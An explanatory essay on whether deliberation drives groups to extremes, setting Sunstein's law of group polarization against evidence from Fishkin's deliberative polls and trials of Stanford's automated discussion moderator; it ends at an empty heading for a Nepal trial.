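# Fishkin's Deliberative Polls, Automated Moderators and Sunstein's Law of Group Polarization

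## What is the law of group polarization, and what is a deliberative poll?

Group polarization is the tendency of people who discuss a question to end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned toward. Social psychologists have studied it since the early 1960s. Around the turn of the century, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought it into political theory, called it a law, and used it to question deliberative democracy, the ideal that people should settle public matters by exchanging reasons. A deliberative poll is an opinion survey that the political scientist James Fishkin devised to put that ideal into practice. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, discusses the subject in small groups with balanced materials and a panel of experts to question, and then answers again in private. If discussion reliably pushes people toward extremes, the second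 answers are not obviously better than the first.

### Sunstein's law

In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) wrote that the members of a deliberating group move toward a more extreme point in whatever direction they leaned before they talked. His Yale Law Journal essay *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000) repeated this definition almost word for word but added that members move this way "predictably."

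"Extreme" here means only further out on whatever scale the experimenter uses. Suppose six people rate nuclear power from −5 to +5, with four of them at +2, one at +1 and one at +3. Sunstein expects them to finish at about +3, which is not extreme in the ordinary sense. The law covers shifts in both the decision a group reaches together and the opinions its members give anonymously afterward, and either shift can occur without the other. Only the private opinions matter for deliberative polls, because participants don't vote as a group.

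The first evidence came from a 1961 experiment on risk by James Stoner, a master's student at MIT. He gave groups of management students a dozen problems, such as how sure someone should be that a new company is sound before leaving a secure job to join it. Twelve of the thirteen groups settled on riskier advice than their typical member had given alone. When the students were asked again in private, 39% had moved toward risk, 16% had moved toward caution, and 45%, as Sunstein reports, had not moved. So even in this first experiment, group polarization described a shift in the average, not in every member's view.

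Later experimenters found problems that reliably pushed groups toward caution instead, such as whether to marry and whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. The two results fit together because groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, whether toward risk or caution. The shift was largest in groups that already leaned strongly, while groups that began near the middle of the scale shifted little.

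### Why groups move outward

Sunstein gives two main explanations for group polarization. The first is the argument pool, the set of arguments that members of a group hear. In his example, neighbors who mildly favor gun control meet after a school shooting. Suppose each arrives with three arguments for stricter rules and one against, and that the arguments in favor differ from person to person while the argument against is always the same. After an hour, everyone has heard many new arguments for stricter rules and no new ones against. Anyone who gives those arguments due weight will favor gun control more strongly, so the group's average position becomes more extreme. Sunstein is explicit that each individual shift may be entirely rational given what the person has heard, so the problem is the skewed sample of arguments rather than anyone's reasoning.

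Two testable predictions follow from this explanation. New arguments against the group's lean should pull it back, and discussion should change little on questions people have heard debated for years, because they already know the arguments. Sunstein cites evidence for both. He adds that people with extreme positions tend to hold them more confidently, and confident speakers are more persuasive, so the pool of arguments can tilt further than a count would suggest.

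The other explanation concerns reputation and self-image. People like to see themselves, and to be seen by others, as holding a certain position relative to those around them, such as a little bolder than most or a little more committed to feminism. Before the discussion they assume that they hold it, but when the others speak, some members discover that they are only average or below it. They shift to recover their relative position, and because several people do this, the group's average shifts too. Conformity alone would not produce this shift, because people who simply copied one another would gather at the starting average.

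In one experiment, people who learned others' positions but heard no reasons still moved about half as far as people who held a discussion. That looks like good support for the reputational account, but Sunstein notes that it is not decisive, because someone may treat others' opinions as evidence about the right answer without caring how he looks to them. Sunstein's shorter essay *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* (2002) adds confidence as a separate explanation. People who learn that others agree with them become more confident, and this makes them more extreme.

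The difference between the explanations matters in practice. A secret ballot might reduce people's concern for their reputation, but it would not help someone who has heard only one side.

### The Colorado experiment

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports Sunstein's best-known demonstration of group polarization, a 2005 experiment with sixty-three citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The researchers formed five groups from each city, usually of six people. *Going to Extremes* (Sunstein, 2009) recounts that they screened for politics by sending home Boulder residents who liked Vice President Dick Cheney and Colorado Springs residents who disliked him. They did not screen anyone on the three issues under discussion: civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action by employers, and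 an international treaty on global warming. Participants rated each proposal anonymously, discussed it for fifteen minutes, tried to agree on a public verdict, and then rated it anonymously again.

In almost every group, the private ratings became more extreme. On affirmative action, the Boulder groups went from mild to strong support, while the Colorado Springs groups, already firmly opposed, became more so. Support for civil unions rose in Boulder and fell in Colorado Springs. The most striking change was on the treaty, where most of the conservatives went from neutral to strongly opposed. Members of the same group also disagreed less with one another afterward, and the gap between the two cities' views grew on all three issues.

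The change on the treaty doesn't quite fit the law. People who start near the middle should move little, but these people moved a long way. The more likely cause is their shared political identity and the arguments that come with it, rather than their shared view of the treaty. Sunstein does hold that a sense of shared identity strengthens the effect. But if identity was the cause, the Colorado result is evidence about conservatives talking to conservatives, and much weaker evidence about six strangers who happen to lean the same way.

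Sunstein finds a similar pattern among federal appeals judges, who sit on randomly assigned panels of three. Across the areas of law where the parties' appointees differ, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 15 percentage points more often than Republican appointees did. The difference was 34 points when judges sat only with appointees of their own party. But in cases on abortion, capital punishment and national security, the make-up of the panel had no effect, apparently because the judges' convictions were too strong for colleagues to change.

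### Where the law gives out

Those three areas are one exception among several. Although Sunstein calls group polarization a law, he describes his findings as "statistical regularities, no more," and admits that the research does not explain when groups stop polarizing. When a question has a factual answer and a member knows it, the group usually moves toward that answer. An unusually persuasive dissenter can also turn a group around, as the lone holdout does in the film *Twelve Angry Men*. Groups whose members think of themselves as "people" shift less than groups of self-described Republicans.

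Groups split evenly between two opposed camps tend to move toward the middle instead of polarizing. In one study, groups of six were made up of three people from each extreme, and their views moved closer together after discussion. They converged most on obscure facts, such as how far Sodom lies below sea level, less on matters of taste, and least on familiar public questions such as the death penalty. Sunstein adds that convergence is less likely if members' positions are fixed or if they know that they belong to rival groups.

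Sunstein argues that a group with plenty of internal disagreement should still polarize if its members, taken together, lean one way. His evidence is a study of punitive damages with 3,000 people in 500 mock juries, in which the size of the shift depended on the median opinion before discussion and not on how widely opinions were spread. The study is imperfect evidence, since monetary awards rose whether they began high or low, seemingly because it is easier to argue for punishing a company harshly than for punishing it lightly. This part of the law bears directly on Fishkin's polls because a small group of randomly chosen citizens, though mixed, will also lean one way on most questions.

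### Three things called polarization

Sunstein uses "group polarization" to mean that a single group moves together in one direction, usually with less disagreement inside it than before. He finds the term "somewhat misleading" because it suggests people moving to two opposite poles. In ordinary speech, "polarization" can mean at least three different changes, and a small invented example shows the differences. Four people, two from each of two parties, rate a plan from −5 to +5. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance of their ratings from the group's average.

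| | Party X | Party Y | Group average | Variance | Gap between party averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | +5, +1 | +3, −1 | +2 | 5 | 2 |
| Outcome A | +3, +3 | +3, +3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome B | +5, −1 | +5, −1 | +2 | 9 | 0 |
| Outcome C | +4, +4 | 0, 0 | +2 | 4 | 4 |

Only outcome A is group polarization in Sunstein's sense, because the average has moved further in the direction it already leaned. This is so even though the four now agree completely, which leaves no gap between the parties. In outcome B, the average has not moved and the parties no longer differ, but the spread of opinion has nearly doubled. Outcome C is partisan polarization, because the parties have moved further apart, although the overall average is unchanged and the overall variance is slightly lower.

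Each group in Colorado contained only one political camp, so group polarization also produced partisan polarization. Boulder groups moved further in one direction and Colorado Springs groups in the other, which widened the gap between the camps. In a mixed group, one kind of polarization can occur without the other, so a finding that Democrats and Republicans moved closer after a discussion does not show whether Sunstein's law held in their groups.

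### What a deliberative poll is

Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in a 1991 book. According to Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, he started from the problem that democracies have found it hard to achieve political equality and deliberation at once. Referendums and primaries give everybody a say, but most people have thought little about what they are voting on. Ancient Athens partly solved this by leaving many key decisions to bodies of several hundred citizens chosen by lot. In the 1930s George Gallup, the pioneer of opinion polling, hoped that polls, together with newspapers and radio, would turn the whole United States into a New England town meeting. Polling revived the random sample but not the discussion, and the typical respondent still answers without much thought.

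A deliberative poll starts with an ordinary survey. The organizers interview a random sample on the subject before inviting anyone to take part, so they can later compare those who come with those who stay at home. In the polls that Fishkin and Luskin review, those who came were only slightly older, better educated and more interested. People who accept the invitation receive a briefing document with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board with members from the opposing sides typically checks the document for balance and accuracy.

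In the weeks that usually pass before the event, participants begin to read and talk about the subject at home, mostly with people like themselves. The organizers of a deliberative poll before Denmark's 2000 referendum on the euro detected this effect by adding a survey on arrival. By then, supporters and opponents of the euro had each learned more of the facts that suited their own side. Over the weekend, both groups learned more of the facts they had been avoiding.

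At the event, the organizers randomly assign people to small groups. A trained moderator encourages shy participants to speak, restrains talkative ones and makes sure the group discusses every major argument in the briefing. The groups reach no verdict and only have to agree on which questions to put to a panel of experts and policymakers with differing views, in sessions that everyone attends. At the end, each participant fills in a confidential questionnaire that repeats the questions from the first interview. Many polls also survey a control group that does not deliberate, to check whether outside events have changed people's opinions.

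Fishkin and Luskin want to know what the public would think under good conditions, and they acknowledge that it doesn't normally think this way. By good conditions they mean discussion that is informed, balanced and civil, weighs arguments on their merits, and covers every view with a substantial following. Philosophers have long asked what people would choose in some idealized situation and answered by reasoning alone. Fishkin and Luskin instead build a rough version of the situation and observe the results. They think these results should carry some weight with policymakers. That depends on opinions having changed for the right reasons, so a shift caused by lopsided groups would undermine it.

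### Sunstein's concession

Sunstein knew of these experiments from the start. In a footnote to the 1999 paper, which he kept in the 2000 essay, he conceded that Fishkin's groups "do not polarize, at least not systematically." But in the body of the 1999 paper, he wrote that much of Fishkin's data seemed to support his own hypothesis, and he attributed the rest to some mixture of statistical noise, the briefing materials and the particular people involved. He dropped that passage from the 2000 essay.

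The figures available to him were mixed. In a British poll on crime, the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent it fell from 57% to 38%. In other polls, the share who wanted more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support rose from 70% to 85%, which fits the law, but the share who wanted divorce to be harder to get rose from 36% to 57%, which does not. These percentages describe whole samples, while the law concerns what happens inside each small group, so they are weak evidence for or against it. Fishkin and Luskin later reported that about half of the small groups had polarized.

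Sunstein attributed the difference to the setting. Fishkin's participants made no group decision, a moderator kept the discussion open, the groups were highly diverse, and the written materials gave detailed arguments for both sides. He seems to put most weight on the materials. They change the argument pool directly, and they also weaken the influence of reputation, because once the materials officially present an argument, it is harder to guess how endorsing it will affect one's standing. He even expected the attempt at balance to shrink large majorities, moving both sides closer to half. Diversity can hardly be the full explanation, since, as he noted, the mock juries were diverse too and still shifted. It was unclear which of the four features accounted for the difference, and five years later Fishkin and Luskin had yet to measure the separate effects of moderators, briefing materials,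 mixed groups and confidential answers.

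## Does balanced, structured discussion stop groups from going to extremes?

Fishkin responds to Sunstein that groups go to extremes under certain conditions, and that a deliberative poll removes those conditions. Sunstein describes two mechanisms: a lopsided argument pool, and social comparison, which makes people adjust their views to keep their standing. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) identify the parts of the poll's design that should weaken each one.

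| Feature of the poll | Mechanism it should weaken | How it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to mixed groups | Argument pool | Members bring arguments from different parties and backgrounds |
| Balanced briefing document | Argument pool | The moderator takes every group through the case for and against each proposal |
| Panels of opposing experts | Argument pool | People who disagree with one another answer the groups' questions |
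| No consensus or group decision | Social comparison | Nobody has to join an emerging majority |
| No votes or shows of hands | Social comparison | Members can air an argument without declaring a position |
| Confidential final answers | Social comparison | Nobody learns what anyone else decided |

The top half of the table is more convincing than the bottom half. Someone who has spent an hour arguing for higher taxes has shown the group where he stands, whatever he later writes on a private form. Sunstein's second mechanism also includes concern for self-image, which a confidential questionnaire doesn't address.

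Blocking both mechanisms would only leave opinion where it was. On questions that divide the parties, Fishkin and colleagues expected partisans to move some way toward the other side. They think most partisans arrive having heard only their own side's case. People reason more carefully when they expect to have to justify their views, so hearing the other side's arguments in this setting should shift their opinions. The discussion seems to matter as well as the reading. In the polls that separated the two, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

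### The test across twenty-one polls

*Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), by Luskin, Sood and colleagues including Fishkin, is the largest test of the argument. It covers twenty-one deliberative polls from 1994 to 2009, eleven in the United States and five in Britain, in which 5,736 people in 372 small groups discussed 139 issues, ranging from crime in Bulgaria to the British monarchy. Each group discussed only the issues in its own poll, which gives 2,601 group-issue pairs.

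The researchers put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and calculated for each pair:

P = (group average after − group average before) × S

S is +1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. P is therefore positive when the group polarizes in Sunstein's sense and negative when it becomes more moderate.

Their example is a group of twenty. Four members start at 0.6, and two start at each of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The average is 0.6, so the group leans slightly in favor and S is +1. If five members each lower their score by 0.1, the average falls to 0.575 and P is −0.025. If the same five each raise their score by 0.1 instead, P is +0.025.

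Across all 2,601 pairs, the average P was −0.022, slightly less movement than in the example and in the opposite direction to what Sunstein's law predicts. Groups polarized in 45.4% of pairs. In the preprint, Luskin and colleagues report that the average differs significantly from zero (p = 0.032), but that 45.4% does not differ significantly from an even split (p = 0.088).

Groups also homogenized slightly. Opinions within the group became less spread out in 59.5% of pairs, and their standard deviation fell by 0.013 on average. In the group of twenty, it would fall by about that much if one person moved from 0.2 to 0.3 and another from 1 to 0.9.

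Participants did change their answers, even though the average shift toward the extremes was near zero. The average participant's answer moved by 0.203, which is most of a step on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." A group's mean answer moved by an average of 0.092 in one direction or the other. Random changes by individuals would largely cancel out in a group of about fifteen, leaving a shift of only about 0.05, so some of this movement must have been shared. Groups moved toward the midpoint about as often as away from it.

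The figure of 2,601 overstates the amount of evidence. Random groups in the same poll tend to lean the same way, and they read the same briefing and hear the same experts, so their results are not independent. Luskin and colleagues allow for this in their significance tests by clustering the groups that discussed the same issue. The number of separate tests is probably closer to 139. Luskin and colleagues also acknowledge that the polls and issues were not randomly selected. The people who developed the method also evaluated it, but the data are public, so others can rerun the calculation.

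### Could chance explain the inward movement?

Mean reversion, the tendency of high or low first answers to be followed by answers nearer the average, could produce some moderation of opinion without any discussion. Suppose a group's true average is 0.50, but chance puts it at 0.53 in the first survey. The formula treats the group as leaning in favor, so when the average returns to 0.50, P is −0.03. P would also be −0.03 if chance had put the first average at 0.47. Near the midpoint, random error therefore always looks like moderation of opinion.

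This does not happen in a group with a clear lean. If the true average is 0.70, a first reading of 0.73 tends to be followed by a lower one, and a first reading of 0.67 by a higher one. Across many groups, these changes cancel out.

Luskin and colleagues do not correct for mean reversion or compare their groups with a control group, but their figures allow a rough upper limit on the effect of mean reversion. Even if every individual change were random, the average of a fifteen-person group would typically be off by about 0.04 in the first survey. Mean reversion would then give an average P of about −0.04 if all the groups truly sat at the midpoint, and the effect would be much smaller if most of them leaned clearly one way. Mean reversion could therefore explain much or perhaps all of the −0.022, so the claim that deliberation makes opinion more moderate is weak. The more important finding,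 that groups do not shift strongly outward, still holds because an error of this size could not mask such a shift. Sorting the members of a control group into imaginary groups of fifteen and applying the same formula to them would measure the effect of mean reversion directly.

### Why did the groups not polarize?

Luskin and colleagues take the near-zero averages as a sign that participants were mostly weighing arguments on their merits. They reason that social pressure would have pushed most groups away from the middle and made their members' opinions more alike, whereas weighing the merits should undo whatever distorted people's opinions beforehand. In daily life, like-minded company and selective media push opinions outward, while inattention and ignorance keep them near the middle. If these two forces are about equally strong, good deliberation should move groups inward about as often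 as outward.

This account would have fitted a slight outward shift just as well, since deliberation might then have been correcting for inattention. Only strong and regular polarization would have counted against it. The near-zero average could also come from group discussion pushing opinion outward and the balanced briefing offsetting that push. Sunstein expected balanced materials to shrink large majorities, so the faint moderation of opinion fits his expectation as well as the researchers'.

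P measures the combined effect of the discussion, the briefing and the experts, so it matters who chooses the arguments. A slanted briefing would move every group the same way, and nobody could tell from the formula. Fishkin relies on an advisory board to check the briefing and on moderators to ask for arguments it left out. In the 2019 poll described below, over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This suggests that the moderators were neutral, but it is weaker evidence that the briefing was balanced, because participants are unlikely to notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it.

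Another objection is that some participants have more influence than others. Arthur Lupia and Anne Norton argued in *Inequality Is Always in the Room* (2017) that deliberation can reinforce differences in power even when everyone in the room appears equal. Luskin and colleagues tested one version of this objection by checking whether groups moved toward the initial views of their male, better-educated or higher-income members. Groups did so in 44.7% to 48.5% of pairs, depending on the kind of advantage. Both sides moved toward each other, and the advantaged usually moved slightly further. This answers the charge that the privileged simply win people over, but the measure cannot detect whether the discussion took place on their terms, which is closer to what Lupia and Norton had in mind.

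### America in One Room

None of the twenty-one polls dates from the most bitter recent years of American politics. In September 2019, Fishkin's team brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, in groups averaging thirteen people. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions at about the same times.

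Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that split the parties most sharply. On each, at least 15% of Democrats began at one end of a scale from 0 to 10 and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, with most of each party on the same side as its most extreme members. After the weekend, the average Democrat and the average Republican were closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the convergence was significantly greater than in the control group. Each party also felt warmer toward the other, by 13 to 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, while the control group's feelings hardly changed.

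The control group matters most for the people who began at 0 or 10. They can only move inward, so some of them will give more moderate answers the second time even if they haven't deliberated. Partisans at the two ends converged on all 26 proposals. Mean reversion could account for some of that movement, but it can't explain why they converged significantly more than their counterparts in the control group on all 26.

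This is strong evidence that partisan polarization fell, but it does not count against Sunstein's law. For example, on the immigration proposal to admit more low-skilled workers in industries that need them, Democrats' average support rose from 7.28 to 8.17 and Republicans' from 4.52 to 6.38, which narrowed the gap between them from 2.76 to 1.79. A group with equal numbers of each party, holding exactly these average views, would have polarized in Sunstein's sense even though the parties converged, because its overall average would have risen from 5.90 to about 7.28.

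The pattern extended beyond one proposal. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues combined the 26 proposals into a policy score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024). The table shows the participants' average scores.

| Issue area | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
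| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The sample began slightly on the liberal side in all five areas and moved further that way in four, with large shifts on immigration and foreign policy. These are averages for the whole sample, while Sunstein's law concerns small groups. But most groups of thirteen drawn at random from this sample would have leaned and moved the same way, so many of them probably polarized on immigration.

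That need not be a failure of deliberation, because participants who hear a fair case from both sides may come to support a proposal more firmly if the arguments for it are better. The direction of a shift therefore cannot show whether something went wrong. Participants moved to the right on the economy, which is some evidence against a liberal slant in the briefing. Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage, for example, fell from 82% to 59%.

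The people who came to Dallas may also have been unusually open to persuasion. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that such events underrepresent the people least interested in the subject. But here the participants and the control group gave similar initial answers to five of seven questions of general political knowledge, and they had nearly identical views of people who strongly disagreed with them. The comparison therefore looks fair, although the participants differed in having agreed to give up a weekend for politics.

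By July 2020, most of the change in scores on immigration, the economy and foreign policy had reversed, and Fishkin and colleagues report that the long-term effect on policy views appears to vanish when compared with the control group. Feelings toward the other party also cooled again. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this fading does not undermine the result, because a deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is fair for a poll that advises a government, but it gives little reason to hope that a single weekend could make a country less divided.

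One difference, in voting intentions, did persist. Shortly before the 2020 election, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden, compared with 44.6% of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening," in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and felt more confident in their opinions. But their own analysis explains only a small part of the difference. The leftward shift over the weekend raised the likelihood of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, and the other changes mainly affected whether people intended to vote at all.

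### Which feature does the work?

A deliberative poll introduces all its features at once, so it cannot show which one prevents group polarization. Experiments on enclave deliberation, discussion among people who already agree, come closer because they remove the mixed groups and keep some of the other features.

In Finland, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä assigned people to like-minded or mixed groups based on their views on immigration, and gave every group a facilitator and rules for discussion. They reported in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015) that the like-minded groups did not polarize, and that people in the anti-immigration groups even became more tolerant of immigration. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund later reported in *Do Discussions in Like-Minded Groups Necessarily Lead to More Extreme Opinions?* (2019) that like-minded groups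 polarized when they talked freely but not when they had a facilitator and rules.

If these results hold up, the way a discussion is run can do much to prevent polarization, even without mixed groups. That would also help explain why like-minded groups became more extreme in Sunstein's Colorado experiment, where they talked only briefly and without a balanced briefing. But two experiments in one country are thin evidence, and other findings are less encouraging. Magdalena Wojcieszak's *Deliberation and Attitude Polarization* (2011), which Fishkin and colleagues cite, found that people with extreme views became more extreme on a number of questions, whereas such people in Dallas moved toward the center.

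The wider literature is just as divided. Didier Caluwaerts and colleagues reviewed research from several disciplines in *Deliberation and Polarization* (2023) and found the studies about evenly split on whether deliberation polarizes people. We would expect roughly this split if the effect depends on how the discussion is designed, since researchers apply the word "deliberation" to anything from an unsupervised chat to a weekend with briefings and experts.

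### A refutation or a limit?

If Sunstein's law is that deliberating groups predictably become more extreme, the twenty-one polls refute it. They are also evidence against his narrower claim, drawn from mock juries, that diverse groups polarize if they lean one way. Most of Fishkin's small groups probably leaned one way on many issues, yet they showed no regular tendency to polarize.

A jury, however, has to agree on an award, while a deliberative poll doesn't ask its members to agree. Luskin and colleagues list this first among their explanations for the different results, because pressure to agree rewards people for joining whichever side is ahead. On that reading, the law still holds for juries, committees and other bodies that must reach a decision, and these are the groups whose extremism matters most. The polls show that the law doesn't hold for every group, but they don't establish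 which groups it does hold for. Luskin and colleagues concede that there is little systematic evidence on what each feature of the polls contributes, and they suggest experiments that vary features such as whether groups seek consensus and whether members are randomly assigned.

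## How does Stanford's automated moderator work, and does it match a human one?

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform is a video-meeting website that keeps most features of a deliberative poll but replaces the human moderator with software. Small groups discuss balanced materials while the software manages turns, keeps time and prompts quiet people to speak. Fishkin and his colleague Alice Siu began the project with Ashish Goel, a Stanford professor of management science. Siu hoped to have hundreds of thousands of groups deliberating at once, but according to Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse*, the team soon realized that it could never train enough human moderators.

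Small pilots began in 2018, and the first events with more than a hundred people followed in 2020. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), the builders' own account of the platform, reports that over 30,000 people had taken part by December 2025. It lists 54 events with at least 100 participants, some of them school exercises rather than polls. The largest, one of Meta's forums, had 7,863 participants from 32 countries and was held in 19 languages.

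### One session, step by step

The software draws participants at random from those who have arrived and fills one room after another, ideally with 8 to 15 people each. Latecomers often end up in the same rooms, so the assignment is not quite random. The group watches instructions on how the buttons work, and the members introduce themselves.

A recording then introduces the first proposal, and arguments for and against it appear beside the video. All microphones are off at first. A participant who wants to talk clicks a button, which turns on the microphone and starts a 45-second countdown. If someone else is already talking, the participant joins a queue that the whole room can see. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, usually to report a sound problem or ask for a clarification, while the speaker's clock pauses. The builders also tried a weighted queue that divided speaking time slightly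 more equally, but they chose the simple one because its order was easier to follow.

Someone who has said nothing for about three minutes gets a pop-up inviting them to speak. If the whole room is silent for 20 seconds, everyone gets one. The software picks the wording from a list of up to 20 prepared texts, some of which quote an argument that the group has barely discussed. Only the recipient sees a personal prompt, whereas a human moderator usually has to call on a quiet person in front of everyone.

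Participants decide when to leave a proposal, within limits. Any of them can call a private vote, and the group moves on if more than half of those who answer agree, with a minimum of two. Reminders appear at 90% and 100% of the allotted time. At 120%, the software stops accepting new speakers, lets the queue finish and moves the group to the next proposal. The last proposal gets no extra time. If a group has 40 minutes for four proposals of equal weight, each is allotted 10 minutes. If the first runs to its 12-minute limit, the other three get 9 minutes and 20 seconds each.

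Ten minutes allows about thirteen full turns, so a group of twelve gets roughly one turn per person on each proposal. Everyone can make a point but has little time to respond to others.

The group usually spends the last 15 minutes writing and choosing questions for the expert panel. Each participant can propose one, and everyone ranks the proposals. The software combines the rankings using a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person ranks it. Starting with the top-ranked question, the group suggests improvements and the author edits the text. Participants then rank the questions in two final rounds to choose the two that go to the panel.

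### What is AI and what is a fixed rule?

Most of the automated moderator would work without any AI.

| Task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Order and length of turns | Fixed rules |
| When to prompt a silent participant | Fixed rules |
| Which neglected argument to quote in a prompt | AI, from a list that people have vetted |
| When to move to the next proposal | Participants' votes and fixed time limits |
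| Transcripts | AI |
| Possible abuse | AI and a word filter flag it, and human supervisors decide what to do |
| Writing and ranking questions in each room | Participants, with a fixed formula to add up the rankings |
| Combining questions from all the rooms | AI, if the organizers choose |

The software does not summarize the discussion, check facts or take positions while people are talking. Fishkin's human moderators work under much the same restrictions, since their guidelines prohibit correcting false statements. AI has the most freedom after the rooms have finished, when organizers can have it group similar questions from different rooms and write one question to represent each group.

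People still supervise the event. They can watch any room without being seen, message a participant, or stop someone from speaking. If the software or a participant reports abuse, the other members of the room vote on the report before a supervisor decides what to do.

### Argument pools and social pressure

Prompts that quote neglected arguments are meant to counter the first of Sunstein's mechanisms, the lopsided argument pool. If his neighbors discussed gun control on the platform, the arguments against it would be on the screen throughout, and a quiet neighbor might get a prompt about one that nobody had raised. But the AI tracks only the arguments on the organizers' list, so it cannot detect a missing one, whereas a human moderator can ask the group what the briefing left out. A false claim also stays in the pool unless another participant challenges it.

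The rules do less to reduce social pressure. The 45-second limit restrains the confident speakers who, in Sunstein's account, make the pool of arguments more one-sided. Votes are private, but they concern only procedure, and participants still reveal their views when they argue for a proposal, as in any deliberative poll.

### The builders' own tests

In 2023 the builders compared a Japanese deliberative poll on the platform with an earlier in-person poll on a very similar topic. Participants were about equally satisfied, and there were early signs that men and women took part more equally online. But nobody had randomly assigned people to the two events, so differences between the participants could have hidden a difference between the moderators. Satisfaction and equal speaking are also weak evidence of whether people's opinions changed in the same way at both events.

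The builders' study of the prompts has a stronger design because the software randomly withheld some of them. Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, compared 27,899 displayed prompts with 5,222 withheld ones. Participants asked to speak within 30 seconds in 10.4% of cases when a prompt appeared and 6.4% when it was withheld. That is a relative increase of about 65%, but only one extra request for every 25 prompts. The first prompt a person received had the largest effect, and by the fourth the effect had disappeared.

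The study also used the language model GPT-4 to rate contributions from 1 to 5 on four criteria, such as whether they gave examples or introduced new ideas. Contributions after a prompt scored 0.03 to 0.07 points higher than those after a skipped prompt, so prompting people did not noticeably lower the quality of their contributions. These ratings are rough. In a check on 30 statements, GPT-4 came closer to the other human raters' average than a single human did, but not as close as three humans together, and the humans often disagreed with each other. The study did not test whether prompts affect opinions.

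### The Finnish trial

The best evidence on opinion change comes from Finland. In November 2023, 671 people discussed four citizens' initiatives in a deliberative poll called the Citizens' Parliament. The organizers randomly assigned 237 of them to the Stanford platform, 234 to Zoom with human moderators, and 200 to a Helsinki hotel with the same team of moderators. All three groups had the same briefing materials and could ask experts questions. Kimmo Grönlund and Kaisa Herne, who also worked on the Finnish study of like-minded groups, led the project. The test was not fully independent, because the research team included Fishkin and Siu, though none of the platform's three main builders.

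The table's opinion and knowledge scores come from preliminary slides by Jäske (2024), one of the researchers. Its satisfaction figures come from the official report by Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*. Opinion scores show average support before and after the weekend, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Automated moderator | Human moderator on video | Human moderator in person |
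|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of supervised drug-use rooms | 5.5 → 6.2 | 5.4 → 5.9 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
| Legal cannabis | 4.1 → 5.4 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 4.1 → 5.6 |
| Keeping fuel prices reasonable | 7.5 → 7.1 | 7.3 → 5.9 | 7.0 → 5.2 |
| Abolishing a tax on diesel vehicles | 6.2 → 5.5 | 6.2 → 5.0 | 6.0 → 4.2 |
| Correct answers to factual questions | 31% → 51% | 32% → 58% | 30% → 54% |
| Very or fairly satisfied | 83% | 93% | 95% |

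Opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings on all four initiatives. Herne and Grönlund, in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode*, conclude that the amount of change differed only slightly and that the setting did not affect the outcome overall. That seems to understate how much less opinion moved with the automated moderator. Averaged over the four initiatives, opinion moved by about 0.8 points with the automated moderator, 1.0 with a human on video and 1.5 in person. On fuel prices the figures were 0.4, 1.4 and 1.8, and with at least 200 people in each setting, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

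Compared with human moderators on video, the automated moderator fell short only on the two fuel questions. On both drug questions, its groups moved slightly more than the video groups, though less than those that met in person. Jäske notes that fuel taxation was technical and difficult, while drug policy was easier to discuss. Perhaps groups need a human moderator only when they don't already know how to talk about a subject. Four questions are too few to settle this, and the moderator was not the only difference between the software and Zoom, since only the software put a timer on each turn.

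The figures show no sign that removing the human moderator brought back group polarization. In all three settings, average opinion on three of the four initiatives ended nearer the midpoint of the scale than it began. Only support for drug-use rooms moved away from the midpoint, and it did so with and without a human moderator. However, each average covers a whole setting, so some groups of ten could still have polarized.

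Participants clearly preferred a human moderator. Of the three groups, those with the automated moderator felt the least heard and the least free to say what they really thought. They also rated their moderator the least even-handed, which is surprising because the system gives everyone the same 45 seconds. Perhaps people judge fairness partly by whether someone seems to be listening. Grönlund and colleagues stress, though, that ratings were high in every setting. Part of the gap comes from meeting in person, since 70% of the hotel participants were "very satisfied," compared with 46% on Zoom and 39% on the platform. Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that Herne still calls the automated version viable because it costs much less.

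### A second trial, in Nepal

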